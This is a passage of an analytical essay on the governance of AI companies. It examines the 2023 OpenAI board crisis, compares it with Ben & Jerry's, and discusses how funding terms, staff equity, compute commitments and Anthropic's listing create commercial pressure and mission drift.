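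Tallarita warned that no board can be relied on to "pull the plug" on an AI system that has become uncontrollable. Lawyers cannot foresee every event when they write a contract, so they usually give one party the right to decide what to do if something unexpected happens. That right is useless if the system no longer responds. He therefore wanted governments to impose controls like those on nuclear proliferation.

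This reading explains the outcome well, including how the board lost even though no one overturned its legal rights. But the directors held out against investors over the weekend and gave in only after almost the entire staff had threatened to leave. The Scientific American article called OpenAI "entirely beholden to the forces of capitalism", which leaves out the employees' role and any loyalty they felt. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* is more accurate because it credits both Microsoft and an "irreplaceable labor force".

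The charter still had some force after the episode. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped the plan in 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The company and the officials would not have spent months on that control if it had meant nothing.

### Could a better-prepared board have succeeded?

WilmerHale's criticisms suggest that the directors could have checked Sutskever's evidence, written an explanation for the staff, spoken to Microsoft and found a successor who supported the decision. Murati, their first choice, did not support it. Jurors saw texts that Altman sent her while he was out of his job, asking whether things were going well or badly. She replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026).

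RTÉ reported that Sutskever testified he spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, so there had been time to prepare a fuller explanation. That could have made a difference because the employees' threat to leave depended on nearly all of them joining it. If even a third had decided to stay, OpenAI might have carried on under a new chief executive.

But most of these preparations required telling people. If the board had approached Microsoft or senior staff, Altman might have found out, and Sutskever had been careful to hide his memo from him. Explaining the decision afterwards had drawbacks too, since much of the evidence had come from Murati, whom the board had just put in charge. Recruiting more experienced directors beforehand would have helped in some ways, but the four votes to remove Altman were a majority only because three seats were empty.

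Preparation would also have done little about Microsoft. Nadella wanted to keep Altman and Brockman close to Microsoft whatever the directors' reasons, and he could have made the same offer after a perfectly run dismissal. A better-run dismissal might therefore have divided the staff and prolonged the fight or won the board better terms, but it is much less certain that it would have kept Altman out.

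The CLS Blue Sky Blog article also concluded from the retreat that boards should have the courage to reverse a decision based on bad information, but that a board that reverses mainly because of outside pressure almost always loses credibility. OpenAI's directors gave way before anyone independent had reviewed their information.

### Can guardians do too much?

Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic usually worry that directors with a public mission will be too weak to resist investors. Fried and Reiter accept that risk but argue that such directors can also overreach. They call them "self-appointed mission guardians", who choose their own successors and can put the mission before investors' returns. Investors cannot replace these directors, and no company can reward them for benefiting society the way it might reward managers for profit. They may therefore harm investors and also bring about the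 opposite of what they wanted, a double failure that Fried and Reiter name after the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To close the deal, it agreed to an eleven-member board with two Unilever appointees and nine independent directors who would choose their own successors. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. For two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private.

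In July 2021, the board decided to end sales in territory Israel controlled beyond its 1967 borders. Israeli law barred the local licensee, Avi Zinger, from refusing customers because of where they lived. Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew his licence, which was due to expire at the end of 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the independent directors publicly disowned that promise.

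At least half a dozen US states then told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and an activist investor urged Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott. In June 2022, Unilever settled with Zinger, the licensee the directors had tried to drop. It gave him the Hebrew trademarks and everything else he needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The directors sued Unilever twice. In 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a new company, which imposed term limits that removed the chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned, and the former directors went to court over the changes.

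Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board failed in the same way. It nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, Altman stayed, and most of the directors left. Sutskever and Murati, whom press reports described as among the more safety-minded leaders, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter write that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe as a result".

The argument accounts for how much damage the directors could do, which a simple story about the power of money misses. But it fits OpenAI less well than Ben & Jerry's. Zinger's new rights are documented, whereas nobody has measured whether OpenAI became more or less safe. Fried and Reiter say only that the crisis may have caused or hastened the departures. Sutskever had already lost responsibilities before the vote, and Murati had wanted Altman to stay, so she is an odd example of safety expertise lost through his return.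 Fried and Reiter also concede that the directors may have dismissed Altman for reasons other than safety, and WilmerHale's findings suggest they did. The investors narrowly avoided a huge loss. By 2026, OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

Even Unilever's losses are hard to attribute to the guardians alone. The company's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but it had also just published disappointing results. Fried and Reiter cite headlines that link the fall to commodity prices and link the chief executive's later departure to a "debacle" over the drug company GSK. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

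An earlier law review article, *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), gives nearly the opposite reading of the Ben & Jerry's affair. It blames a parent company that nobody could restrain and argues for stronger legal protection for the subsidiary. Both accounts fit the same facts. The independent directors had enough power to start a conflict with Unilever but not enough to win it, and Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that the directors may have misjudged the limits of their power. OpenAI's directors had far wider legal powers and made a similar mistake. In both cases, the danger may have come less from directors having too much power than from their acting as though they had more than they did.

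The remedy depends on which diagnosis is right. Fried and Reiter favour letting a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians, as Anthropic does, and admit that this makes the guardians less able to protect the public. If the problem was a gap between legal and practical power, a board could instead try to secure allies, information and a successor before it acts.

### Did the system correct a mistake?

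Altman has blamed the dismissal on misunderstandings. Nadella suspected "jealousy" or miscommunication, California Insider reported. These explanations make it easy to see the outcome as a success, in which the people who knew the company best corrected a small board's unfounded decision. The limited checking of Sutskever's memo, his later change of heart, and WilmerHale's conclusion that Altman's conduct did not require his removal all support this view.

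The main problem is that the directors agreed to take Altman back more than two weeks before the new board hired WilmerHale. When the employees signed their letter, they had not seen the memo or heard from most of the witnesses, so they could not have known whether the complaints were unfounded. Their pressure would have worked just as well against a dismissal backed by overwhelming evidence. Because the outcome did not depend on whether the board was right, the process was not a way to correct mistakes, even if it happened to reverse one.

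Later evidence has not shown that the complaints about Altman were baseless. Several former colleagues described under oath the conduct that had worried the directors. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) notes that Musk's lawyers used this testimony to attack Altman's credibility, so the jury heard it as part of an adversary's case. The judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, but the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission and did not settle whether the board should have fired Altman.

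This is the hardest of the four readings to defend. The leverage of staff and Microsoft best explains why the dismissal didn't last, and the directors' poor preparation helps explain why it was reversed so quickly and completely.

### Commercial pressure, pace and control

The episode is strong evidence of commercial pressure. OpenAI's business needed outside money on a scale that only a few companies could provide, and OpenAI used recorded testimony from McCauley and Murati to make that point at trial. The people who supplied the money, and the employees who hoped to sell shares, could put enough pressure on the board to make it reverse a decision. Mission drift is gradual, so this is not yet an example of it, but it suggests how drift could happen without another confrontation. Every later director knows how a confrontation might end, and may give way to avoid one.

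WilmerHale ruled out the pace of development as a reason for the dismissal, so the 2023 episode shows less about that issue. Competition mattered in another way, because it gave Altman and his colleagues other places to work. Fried and Reiter expect this to discourage future boards too, since engineers could take an abandoned project to a rival or start a company to pursue it. They add that guardians at one or two firms would achieve little while other firms could rush into the markets they gave up.

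The episode offers no technical evidence that control lags behind capability, because no AI system escaped or resisted its developers. It does show how little a board can know. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, according to a live blog by Robertson and Lopatto (2026). She wasn't surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed". The directors were responsible for the safe development of a powerful technology, but they relied on the chief executive to tell them about it. When they stopped trusting him, they had to rely on complaints from his subordinates.

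### What a single case can support

OpenAI in 2023 was unusual even among AI companies. It had a depleted board, a large share sale under way, a chief executive on whom its funding depended, and a partner that wanted to hire all its staff and had the computing power for their work. The dismissal might have lasted if any one of these conditions had been absent, but we can't know.

Comparable cases add little evidence. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where guardians could override investors despite a sharp conflict between mission and profit. They exclude Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla, which have mission-minded owners but no outside investors to override. They also exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling charities need the companies to make money. According to Fortune (2026), one of the three failed, one has already had a meltdown, and the third, Anthropic, has filed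 confidentially for a public listing.

Public crises are also a biased sample of how boards use their power. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's say that in 2008 they objected to the closure of a Vermont factory and Unilever agreed to keep it open. Hardly anyone outside the company would have noticed. If directors at an AI company talked a chief executive out of a risky release in the same way, the public would probably never hear of it.

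## How does commercial pressure change what a company pursues?

A company's priorities can change without an open fight like the one OpenAI's directors lost in 2023. The usual explanation starts from a model in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017), which shows how a listed company can do harm that most of its shareholders oppose.

### How shareholders sell what they would vote to keep

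Suppose a company is worth $100 million if its managers run it responsibly and $110 million if they care only about profit. The profit-first strategy does $20 million of damage to outsiders. The current managers are responsible, and a hundred shareholders own equal stakes worth $1 million each. A bidder who cares only about money offers $1.05 million a stake, or $105 million for the whole company, and promises to buy every stake he can get. If he wins a majority, he says, he will force out the shareholders who didn't sell and pay them only $1.02 million a stake.

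A shareholder who dislikes the damage still does better by selling. If she expects the bid to fail, she can sell for $1.05 million and buy the same stake back for $1 million. If she expects it to succeed, she gets $1.05 million by selling and $1.02 million by holding out. Her sale decides the outcome only if exactly 50 of the other 99 shareholders sell, which is so unlikely that she barely feels responsible. Everyone else reasons the same way, so the bidder pays $105 million for a company that is worth $110 million to him.

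A vote would change her reasoning. An individual vote matters only if it is decisive, so Hart and Zingales assume that people vote as though their own vote will decide the outcome. They give each person a weight, λ, which runs from 0 for someone who ignores harm to others to 1 for someone who counts it in full. Our shareholder's portion of the damage is $200,000, and the bid offers her an extra $50,000. She votes against the bid if λ × $200,000 is more than $50,000, which is true for any λ above 0.25. If most shareholders care that much, the group will reject a bid that each of them would have accepted alone.

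Takeovers don't work in the other direction. A well-meaning buyer would have to pay at least $110 million for the profit-first company and, after cleaning it up, would own one worth $100 million. Others who share his concern would rather someone else took the loss. Hart and Zingales conclude that an unrestricted takeover market pushes companies towards indifference to the harm they do, a tendency they call amoral drift.

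In 2017 they thought the danger was no longer that great. Delaware courts had made it hard to offer holdouts a much lower price. Many companies also had "poison pills", which defend against hostile bids by in effect forcing the bidder to win a shareholder vote. But many directors and fund managers still believed, wrongly in the authors' view, that the law obliged them to maximise shareholder value.

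### What survives when guardians control the board

The model assumes that there are many small shareholders who are free to sell, and a bidder who gains control by buying most of the shares. It also assumes that people feel responsible for harm only when their own decision causes it, and that nobody can undo the harm cheaply.

The takeover part of the argument fails for a private company controlled by guardians. It has few investors, and some hold enough shares to know that their decisions matter. More importantly, a bidder who bought their shares would not gain control of the board. Anthropic kept that protection after it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes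 on most other matters. A bidder therefore could not gain control of Anthropic even by buying every share on the market.

The same design also rules out the remedy Hart and Zingales preferred, letting shareholders vote on broad questions of policy. Anthropic's public shareholders may care a great deal about safety, but they cannot outvote the founders or the trust. Hart and Zingales had doubts about the alternatives because they thought courts would struggle to enforce a mission written into a charter, and that a board that picks its own like-minded successors makes bad managers hard to remove.

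Their point about responsibility also applies to employees. An engineer with shares in an AI company can tell herself, as the small shareholder does, that one person's objection would change nothing. Hart and Zingales also mention in a footnote that a founder who wanted managers to pursue profit could have the company take on a lot of debt or tie managers' pay strongly to profits. AI companies now have something close to both, because they owe suppliers huge fixed sums and pay their staff partly in shares.

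### Superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts the idea to companies that no outsider can take over. Stakeholders are the people a business affects besides its shareholders, such as staff, suppliers and neighbours. Reformers usually see them as victims of the profit motive. The chapter argues that AI companies turned two of these groups, their employees and their suppliers of computing power, into "superstakeholders" by giving them large stakes in future profits. These two groups now want what shareholders want, and have more power to get it because the companies cannot operate without them.

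Owning shares changes which risks people prefer. An engineer on a fixed salary gains little if a gamble succeeds and may lose her job if it fails, so she has reason to prefer a stable company. So does a supplier who is waiting for payment. Shares give both of them part of the gains. AI engineers also have less to fear from failure than most employees, because another company would soon hire them.

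According to the chapter, start-ups pay staff in shares because they have little cash and banks are unwilling to lend to them. A company could improve the incentive by making the number of shares depend on meeting safety goals, typically over three years. But safety is hard to measure, and a danger that may appear in decades won't worry someone whose shares arrive in three years. A company could also pay its staff in cash raised by selling unusual kinds of debt. It would not have to repay some bonds if it met its social goals, and other debt would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission. But it would be difficult to find enough investors to buy this debt.

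The chapter first predicts that corporate governance tools "will continue to fail" to prevent drift at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. It ends with the weaker claim that drift "may still be inevitable", and argues that citizens who take the danger seriously should not leave it to companies.

The milder version fits the evidence better. The chapter's main case is the fight over Altman, and its account of what happened there is openly speculative. Its explanation of why companies pay in shares is also out of date. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so it could afford to pay much more in cash, although employees may well prefer shares that keep rising.

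### Conditions attached to funding

Investors without a board seat can still influence a company by attaching conditions to their money. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024. The newsletter The Peak, citing documents seen by the New York Times, reported that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit enterprise within two years. It also put OpenAI's spending on training models that year at about $7 billion, so the debt would have nearly equaled a year's training costs.

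Other accounts of the terms differ. Computing's *OpenAI’s record funding round comes with strings attached* cites a Wall Street Journal report that investors could withdraw their money if the conversion failed. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* cites a Reuters report that only some investors could renegotiate or withdraw their money. Investors may have had different terms. In all three accounts, keeping the old structure would have put some of the money at risk.

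SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, added a tighter deadline when it led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in 2025. NBC Miami reported that SoftBank said it could cut its total investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December. Fortune (2025) described this as an incentive to restructure quickly.

The deadlines made it harder for OpenAI's nonprofit to hold out for a better price. It was supposed to receive fair compensation for giving up control, and Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* cited reports of a stake worth about $37.5 billion. A seller who can wait usually gets more, but the directors who had to protect the nonprofit also governed the business, and they knew that waiting could cost the business billions.

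OpenAI completed the restructuring in 2025, after 18 months of negotiation that involved two state attorneys general, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. The investors got the new legal form they wanted, but the nonprofit kept control. The episode shows that funding terms can make it financially costly to refuse a change. OpenAI's leaders also wanted a structure that made it easier to raise money, so the episode doesn't prove that the directors would have refused without those terms.

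By 2026, investors were making funding conditional on other goals. Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI's $122 billion round, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). A board that wanted to delay both would have to justify putting $35 billion at risk.

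### Staff paid in shares

The share sale that OpenAI's crisis had endangered went ahead in February 2024. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* puts the company's value in that sale at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Employees' shares, which investors had considered writing down to nothing during the crisis, had therefore nearly tripled in value over that year.

A person with most of her savings in one company will find it easier to believe that its next product is safe enough, even if she isn't greedy. The 2023 letter is still the only well-documented case of staff using their leverage against a board.

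Anthropic's employees could start selling shares sooner than most other holders. The Tech Portal reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading, while the founders must wait for up to a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi, finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the people with the most to gain from a higher share price can overrule trustees who have no financial stake in it.

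### A partner's computing power

OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show how much it relied on Microsoft. About 81 per cent of its cost of revenue went to Microsoft, as did close to half of its $34 billion in total costs, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The Harvard Law Review chapter notes that Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

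As a supplier, Microsoft can influence OpenAI without making threats, because OpenAI's managers know that their plans depend on Microsoft's goodwill. Microsoft earns more when OpenAI sells more, but it may still want caution in some cases, because it would also lose money and customers if there were a disaster at OpenAI.

Anthropic spreads its purchases over several suppliers, which makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms. But many of these suppliers are also investors. Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, and Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, but many still have reason to prefer growth because they profit both when Anthropic buys computing power and when its shares rise.

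### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic has also promised to buy far more computing power than it can pay for from its present revenue. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) cites a Reuters report on a leaked draft of the prospectus, which put the commitments at about $518 billion over ten years. Anthropic would owe roughly 80 per cent of that whether or not its customers used the capacity. The amended filing of 2 November listed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion of this within 12 months.

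Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Its commitments for the next year slightly exceed a year of revenue at that rate, and its total commitments exceed 13 years of it. Revenue had grown by 47 per cent in a single quarter, so the burden will be lighter than this comparison implies if the growth continues, but the company needs it to continue.

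Revenue can fall much faster than these bills. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts the commitments with customers who can leave at any time. Most customers pay for what they use. Anthropic warned that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of defaulting on its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

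Spending commitments could make it harder for a board to delay a model over safety concerns. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is ready. At that rate, the company would owe about $9.3 billion during a three-month delay. Existing models would still bring in money, but the company would get a smaller return on the capacity it had bought for the new one.

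Anthropic could currently afford such a delay. Its cash in September and the roughly $79 billion it expected from the listing total about three times the commitments due within a year. The pressure would be much greater if growth stalled after the company had spent that money.

Depending on a few large customers can have a similar effect, because each can threaten to leave unless it gets faster releases or looser restrictions. The clearest example in Anthropic's filing concerns the cloud companies that help distribute its models. They also sell competing models, and Anthropic warned that they could favour their own in pricing, placement and access to computing power. This is much weaker evidence than OpenAI's funding terms because it only describes what might happen.

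### Preparing for the stock market

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a listing. It had not decided when to go public and said it might take a while, because some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). OpenAI didn't say which things. They could include costly safety measures, but also heavy spending or another restructuring. In either case, the company seems to expect that a listing would make some of its plans harder to carry out.

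Anthropic went ahead with the listing, and its shares rose more than 34 per cent on the first day. A listed company has to report every quarter, and investors' response is public. In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Managers who announce a delay after a quarter like that can expect the share price to fall, reducing the value of their colleagues' savings. Now that Anthropic is listed, it is also subject to the lower threshold for suing over how a public benefit corporation balances its interests. Shareholders could in principle sue Anthropic for neglecting its mission, but lawsuits are more likely to come from investors who have lost money.

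Preparing a prospectus may already change how a company presents itself. According to thezvi, Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and made clear that it would not slow down alone. That may reflect lawyers' usual caution when writing for investors. A prospectus is poor evidence of how a company will behave, but investors who relied on it when buying shares may object if the company acts differently.

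### The case for revenue

The people who run these companies deny that making money conflicts with their mission. On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He argued that a stronger financial position only strengthened the company's resolve.

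His argument has considerable merit. Safety researchers need advanced models to study, and those models cost billions. A company that can't afford them also has little influence over what its rivals build or what governments require. OpenAI justified its restructuring by saying that donations and capped returns could not cover the cost of advanced AI. A charity that had kept its structure but run out of money would have protected nobody. Wealth may also make a company more independent. A company with $200 billion in the bank can turn down a customer or an investor's conditions more easily than one that needs new funding within months.

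Customers can also push a company toward safety. As Observer points out, a business that uses Claude has to answer for Claude's mistakes, so it has good reason to pay for a reliable model. Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and finances. If so, even a board that cared only about profit would spend heavily on safety.

Hart and Zingales describe a version of the argument about staying at the frontier. If a responsible company loses its market to a dirtier rival, the rival may do more damage than the responsible company would have done by compromising. They ask whether it is acceptable to do bad things that others would do anyway, and leave the question open.

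The economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and leave good works to their owners. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only if the money can undo the harm done in earning it, so the case for revenue is weakest where it can't. In their example, Walmart shareholders who worry about mass shootings may do more good by stopping the company from selling high-capacity gun magazines than by giving the profits to gun control. Similarly, income from a model can pay for research that makes the next one safer, but it may not undo the harm if somebody uses the current one to build a weapon.

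The argument about customers has a similar limit. Customers will pay to avoid mistakes that hurt them, such as faulty code or leaked data. They have much less reason to pay to protect strangers, and some will prefer a model with fewer restrictions. Revenue therefore gives a company a strong incentive to make its models reliable in ordinary use, but a much weaker one to prevent the large-scale harms that led the founders to distrust profit.

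### What would separate the two views

A company can have rising revenue, larger safety teams and sincere speeches whether or not its mission has drifted. Safeguards that cost money and that customers would not miss are more useful evidence. If a company repeatedly delays models to prevent harm to outsiders, accepts the loss and keeps the safeguard when a rival does not, that would be strong evidence against drift. A delay after a public scandal would be weaker evidence, because a purely commercial company might do the same.

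Spending on safety is informative only as a share of the company's total resources. If revenue pays for safety, the share of staff and computing power devoted to it should hold steady or rise as the company grows. If the company is drifting from its mission, safety spending could increase every year while its share falls. The company would also have to keep its definition of safety research the same, because work that makes a product more pleasant to use can easily be counted as safety research.

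The timing of a company's decisions could also be evidence of commercial pressure. If a company relaxed its rules or shortened its testing shortly before a funding deadline or quarterly results, that would prove little by itself, since companies also change rules because they have learned something. But if this happened before several deadlines, it would be hard to explain without commercial pressure, especially if the company's own safety staff had objected each time.

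A bad year would best test how commercial pressure affects Anthropic's pursuit of its mission. The company has so far had fast growth and plenty of cash, so it has rarely had to choose between paying its bills and pursuing that mission. If growth slowed while its bills kept rising, Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary would become expensive to keep.

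## Have OpenAI and Anthropic drifted from their missions?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed some of their early commitments, and outsiders can check each change. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the two companies with Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation that also says it builds AI for humanity's benefit. Lévesque concludes that all three, whatever their legal structure, end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". That is a sweeping claim, and a company may also change a rule because it learned that the rule didn't work.

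### A test for drift

Four questions help to separate drift from adaptation:

1. Did a binding commitment become weaker?
2. Did the change favour investors?
3. Did the company explain the change before making it?
4. Did anything of similar strength replace the commitment?

A binding commitment is a legal duty, or a public promise precise enough for outsiders to tell whether the company kept it. A change counts as drift if it weakened such a commitment and benefited investors, and nothing comparable replaced what was lost. If the company replaced only part of what it gave up, the change is partial drift. Explaining the change in advance counts in the company's favour because it gives regulators, staff and critics time to object, but it can't make up for a lost commitment.

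The test will miss a slow shift in budgets or hiring, which could matter more than any single decision. It also favours a company that promised little.

### OpenAI's mission statement

US charities describe their mission each year on a tax form that the Internal Revenue Service makes public. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) gives OpenAI's wording in every filing. In 2016, OpenAI's goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans and capabilities openly.

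OpenAI dropped the sentence about open sharing from its filing for 2018. In the filing for 2021, its aim changed from helping the world build AI to building general-purpose AI itself. A year later, it added that this should be AI that "safely benefits humanity". In the form for 2024, which became public in November 2025, OpenAI cut the statement to one aim, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The statement no longer included the promise to be unconstrained by financial return or any mention of safety.

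Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, was the first to notice the changes. In a February 2026 article in The Conversation, he called them an explicit signal that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of the safety of its products. He also warned that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's mentioned it.

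OpenAI says that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". It had already used the short version in 2019, when it announced the capped-profit company, although at the time it added that it would try to build safe AGI. The word "safely" appeared only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, but all the earlier filings referred to safe AI technology in some form. The phrase about financial return had described OpenAI poorly since it took on investors.

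The new wording did not by itself weaken a binding commitment, because a tax form only reports a charity's mission, and directors' duties come from the law and the company's founding documents. Under the terms of the 2025 restructuring, directors of OpenAI's business must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. But Ebrahim's warning applies to that duty too. A director who wanted to release a risky model could argue that humanity would benefit from having it sooner, and the mission's wording would not rule out that argument.

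### The computing power promised to alignment research

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Outsiders could in principle measure whether it kept this promise. A new team called Superalignment would do the work under Ilya Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike.

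The pledge was smaller than it sounds because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. If OpenAI's total capacity grew tenfold, the pledged fifth would be 2 per cent of the new total.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week and said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Remember Who Did What, a Japanese website that records companies' conduct, dates the end of the team to 17 May and lists the pledge as unfulfilled. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, claims that the 2024 departures removed nearly every senior figure who had put safety before speed. This is hard to verify because people leave for many reasons and Sutskever had already lost much of his role.

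Altman said in August 2024 that OpenAI was still committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This could be more than it originally pledged, but the category of "safety efforts" is much broader. It could include filters that stop ChatGPT from giving offensive answers, which OpenAI would need anyway to sell the product.

The evidence so far points to drift. OpenAI replaced a specific promise with a vaguer one and explained the change only after the team had gone. Investors gained indirectly, because computing power that researchers don't use is available for products. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much computing power each kind of work received.

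### The end of capped returns

The cap on investors' returns was part of OpenAI's legal structure, so OpenAI weakened a binding commitment when it removed the cap in October 2025. Investors and employees now hold ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the cap and received about 26 per cent of the company, worth around $130 billion at the time. Microsoft received about 27 per cent.

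Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees collect a hypothetical $1 trillion between them. Comparing the old arrangement with the new one on this basis ignores any later change in the nonprofit's stake.

| Total OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26 per cent stake |
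|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If the caps add up to C and the total payout is V, the nonprofit does equally well under both arrangements when V − C = 0.26V, or when V is about 1.35 times C. It does better with the stake below that point and worse above it, by an amount that grows as V rises. The founders had designed the cap for those extreme outcomes. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a review of OpenAI's first year under the new terms, acknowledges that the cap would have limited investors' influence if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful, and that the stake lets the nonprofit start spending sooner.

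OpenAI explained this change in advance, and officials in two states won concessions before allowing it. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission, but much better than OpenAI's first proposal.

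Ebrahim thinks the regulators should have asked for more. When Health Net, a California nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80 per cent of its equity to a charitable foundation. But OpenAI had outside investors with existing claims, and its nonprofit could hardly have kept that much without reducing them. Ebrahim also writes that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control, which confuses ownership with control. The nonprofit holds about a quarter of the shares but still appoints all the directors of the business.

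Removing the cap is best described as partial drift. Investors gained most in the outcomes the cap was meant to cover, but the nonprofit received something valuable in return.

### What the nonprofit has done with its stake

The OpenAI Foundation's holding has grown in value since the restructuring. At the end of 2025, it was worth about $167 billion, including $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the holding at close to $200 billion, about 23 per cent of the $852 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI in March. If the two figures are comparable, the Foundation's percentage has fallen, as one would expect after OpenAI issued new shares to raise money.

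OpenAI's nonprofit has spent very little by comparison. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up the for-profit business. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, nearly all of it through a programme that funded 208 community organisations, according to Observer (2026).

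In October 2025, the Foundation promised to spend $25 billion, without saying by when. In March 2026, it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year on areas such as health research, jobs and protection against AI's risks. That is around half a per cent of its holding, whereas a private foundation would have to spend 5 per cent, or about $10 billion.

The Foundation had good reasons to start slowly. It hired its first full-time staff only in March, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to turn into cash. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that it was equally important whether OpenAI's product was serving humanity as the founders had envisioned.

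Testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, is more troubling than the low spending. Asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the for-profit company "ensures safety". The restructuring terms still make the nonprofit responsible for overseeing safety. If its own chair sees it mainly as a grantmaker, its purpose may have narrowed without any change to its legal documents.

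### The "Report Card" and OpenAI's answers

*OpenAI Report Card (2026)*, an advocacy website published a year after the restructuring, grades the company on how well it has kept its side of the deal. The site probably comes from EyesOnOpenAI, which also wrote to Bonta in 2026. The Economic Security Project describes EyesOnOpenAI as a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups. The site starts from the premise that "it was never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission before profit.

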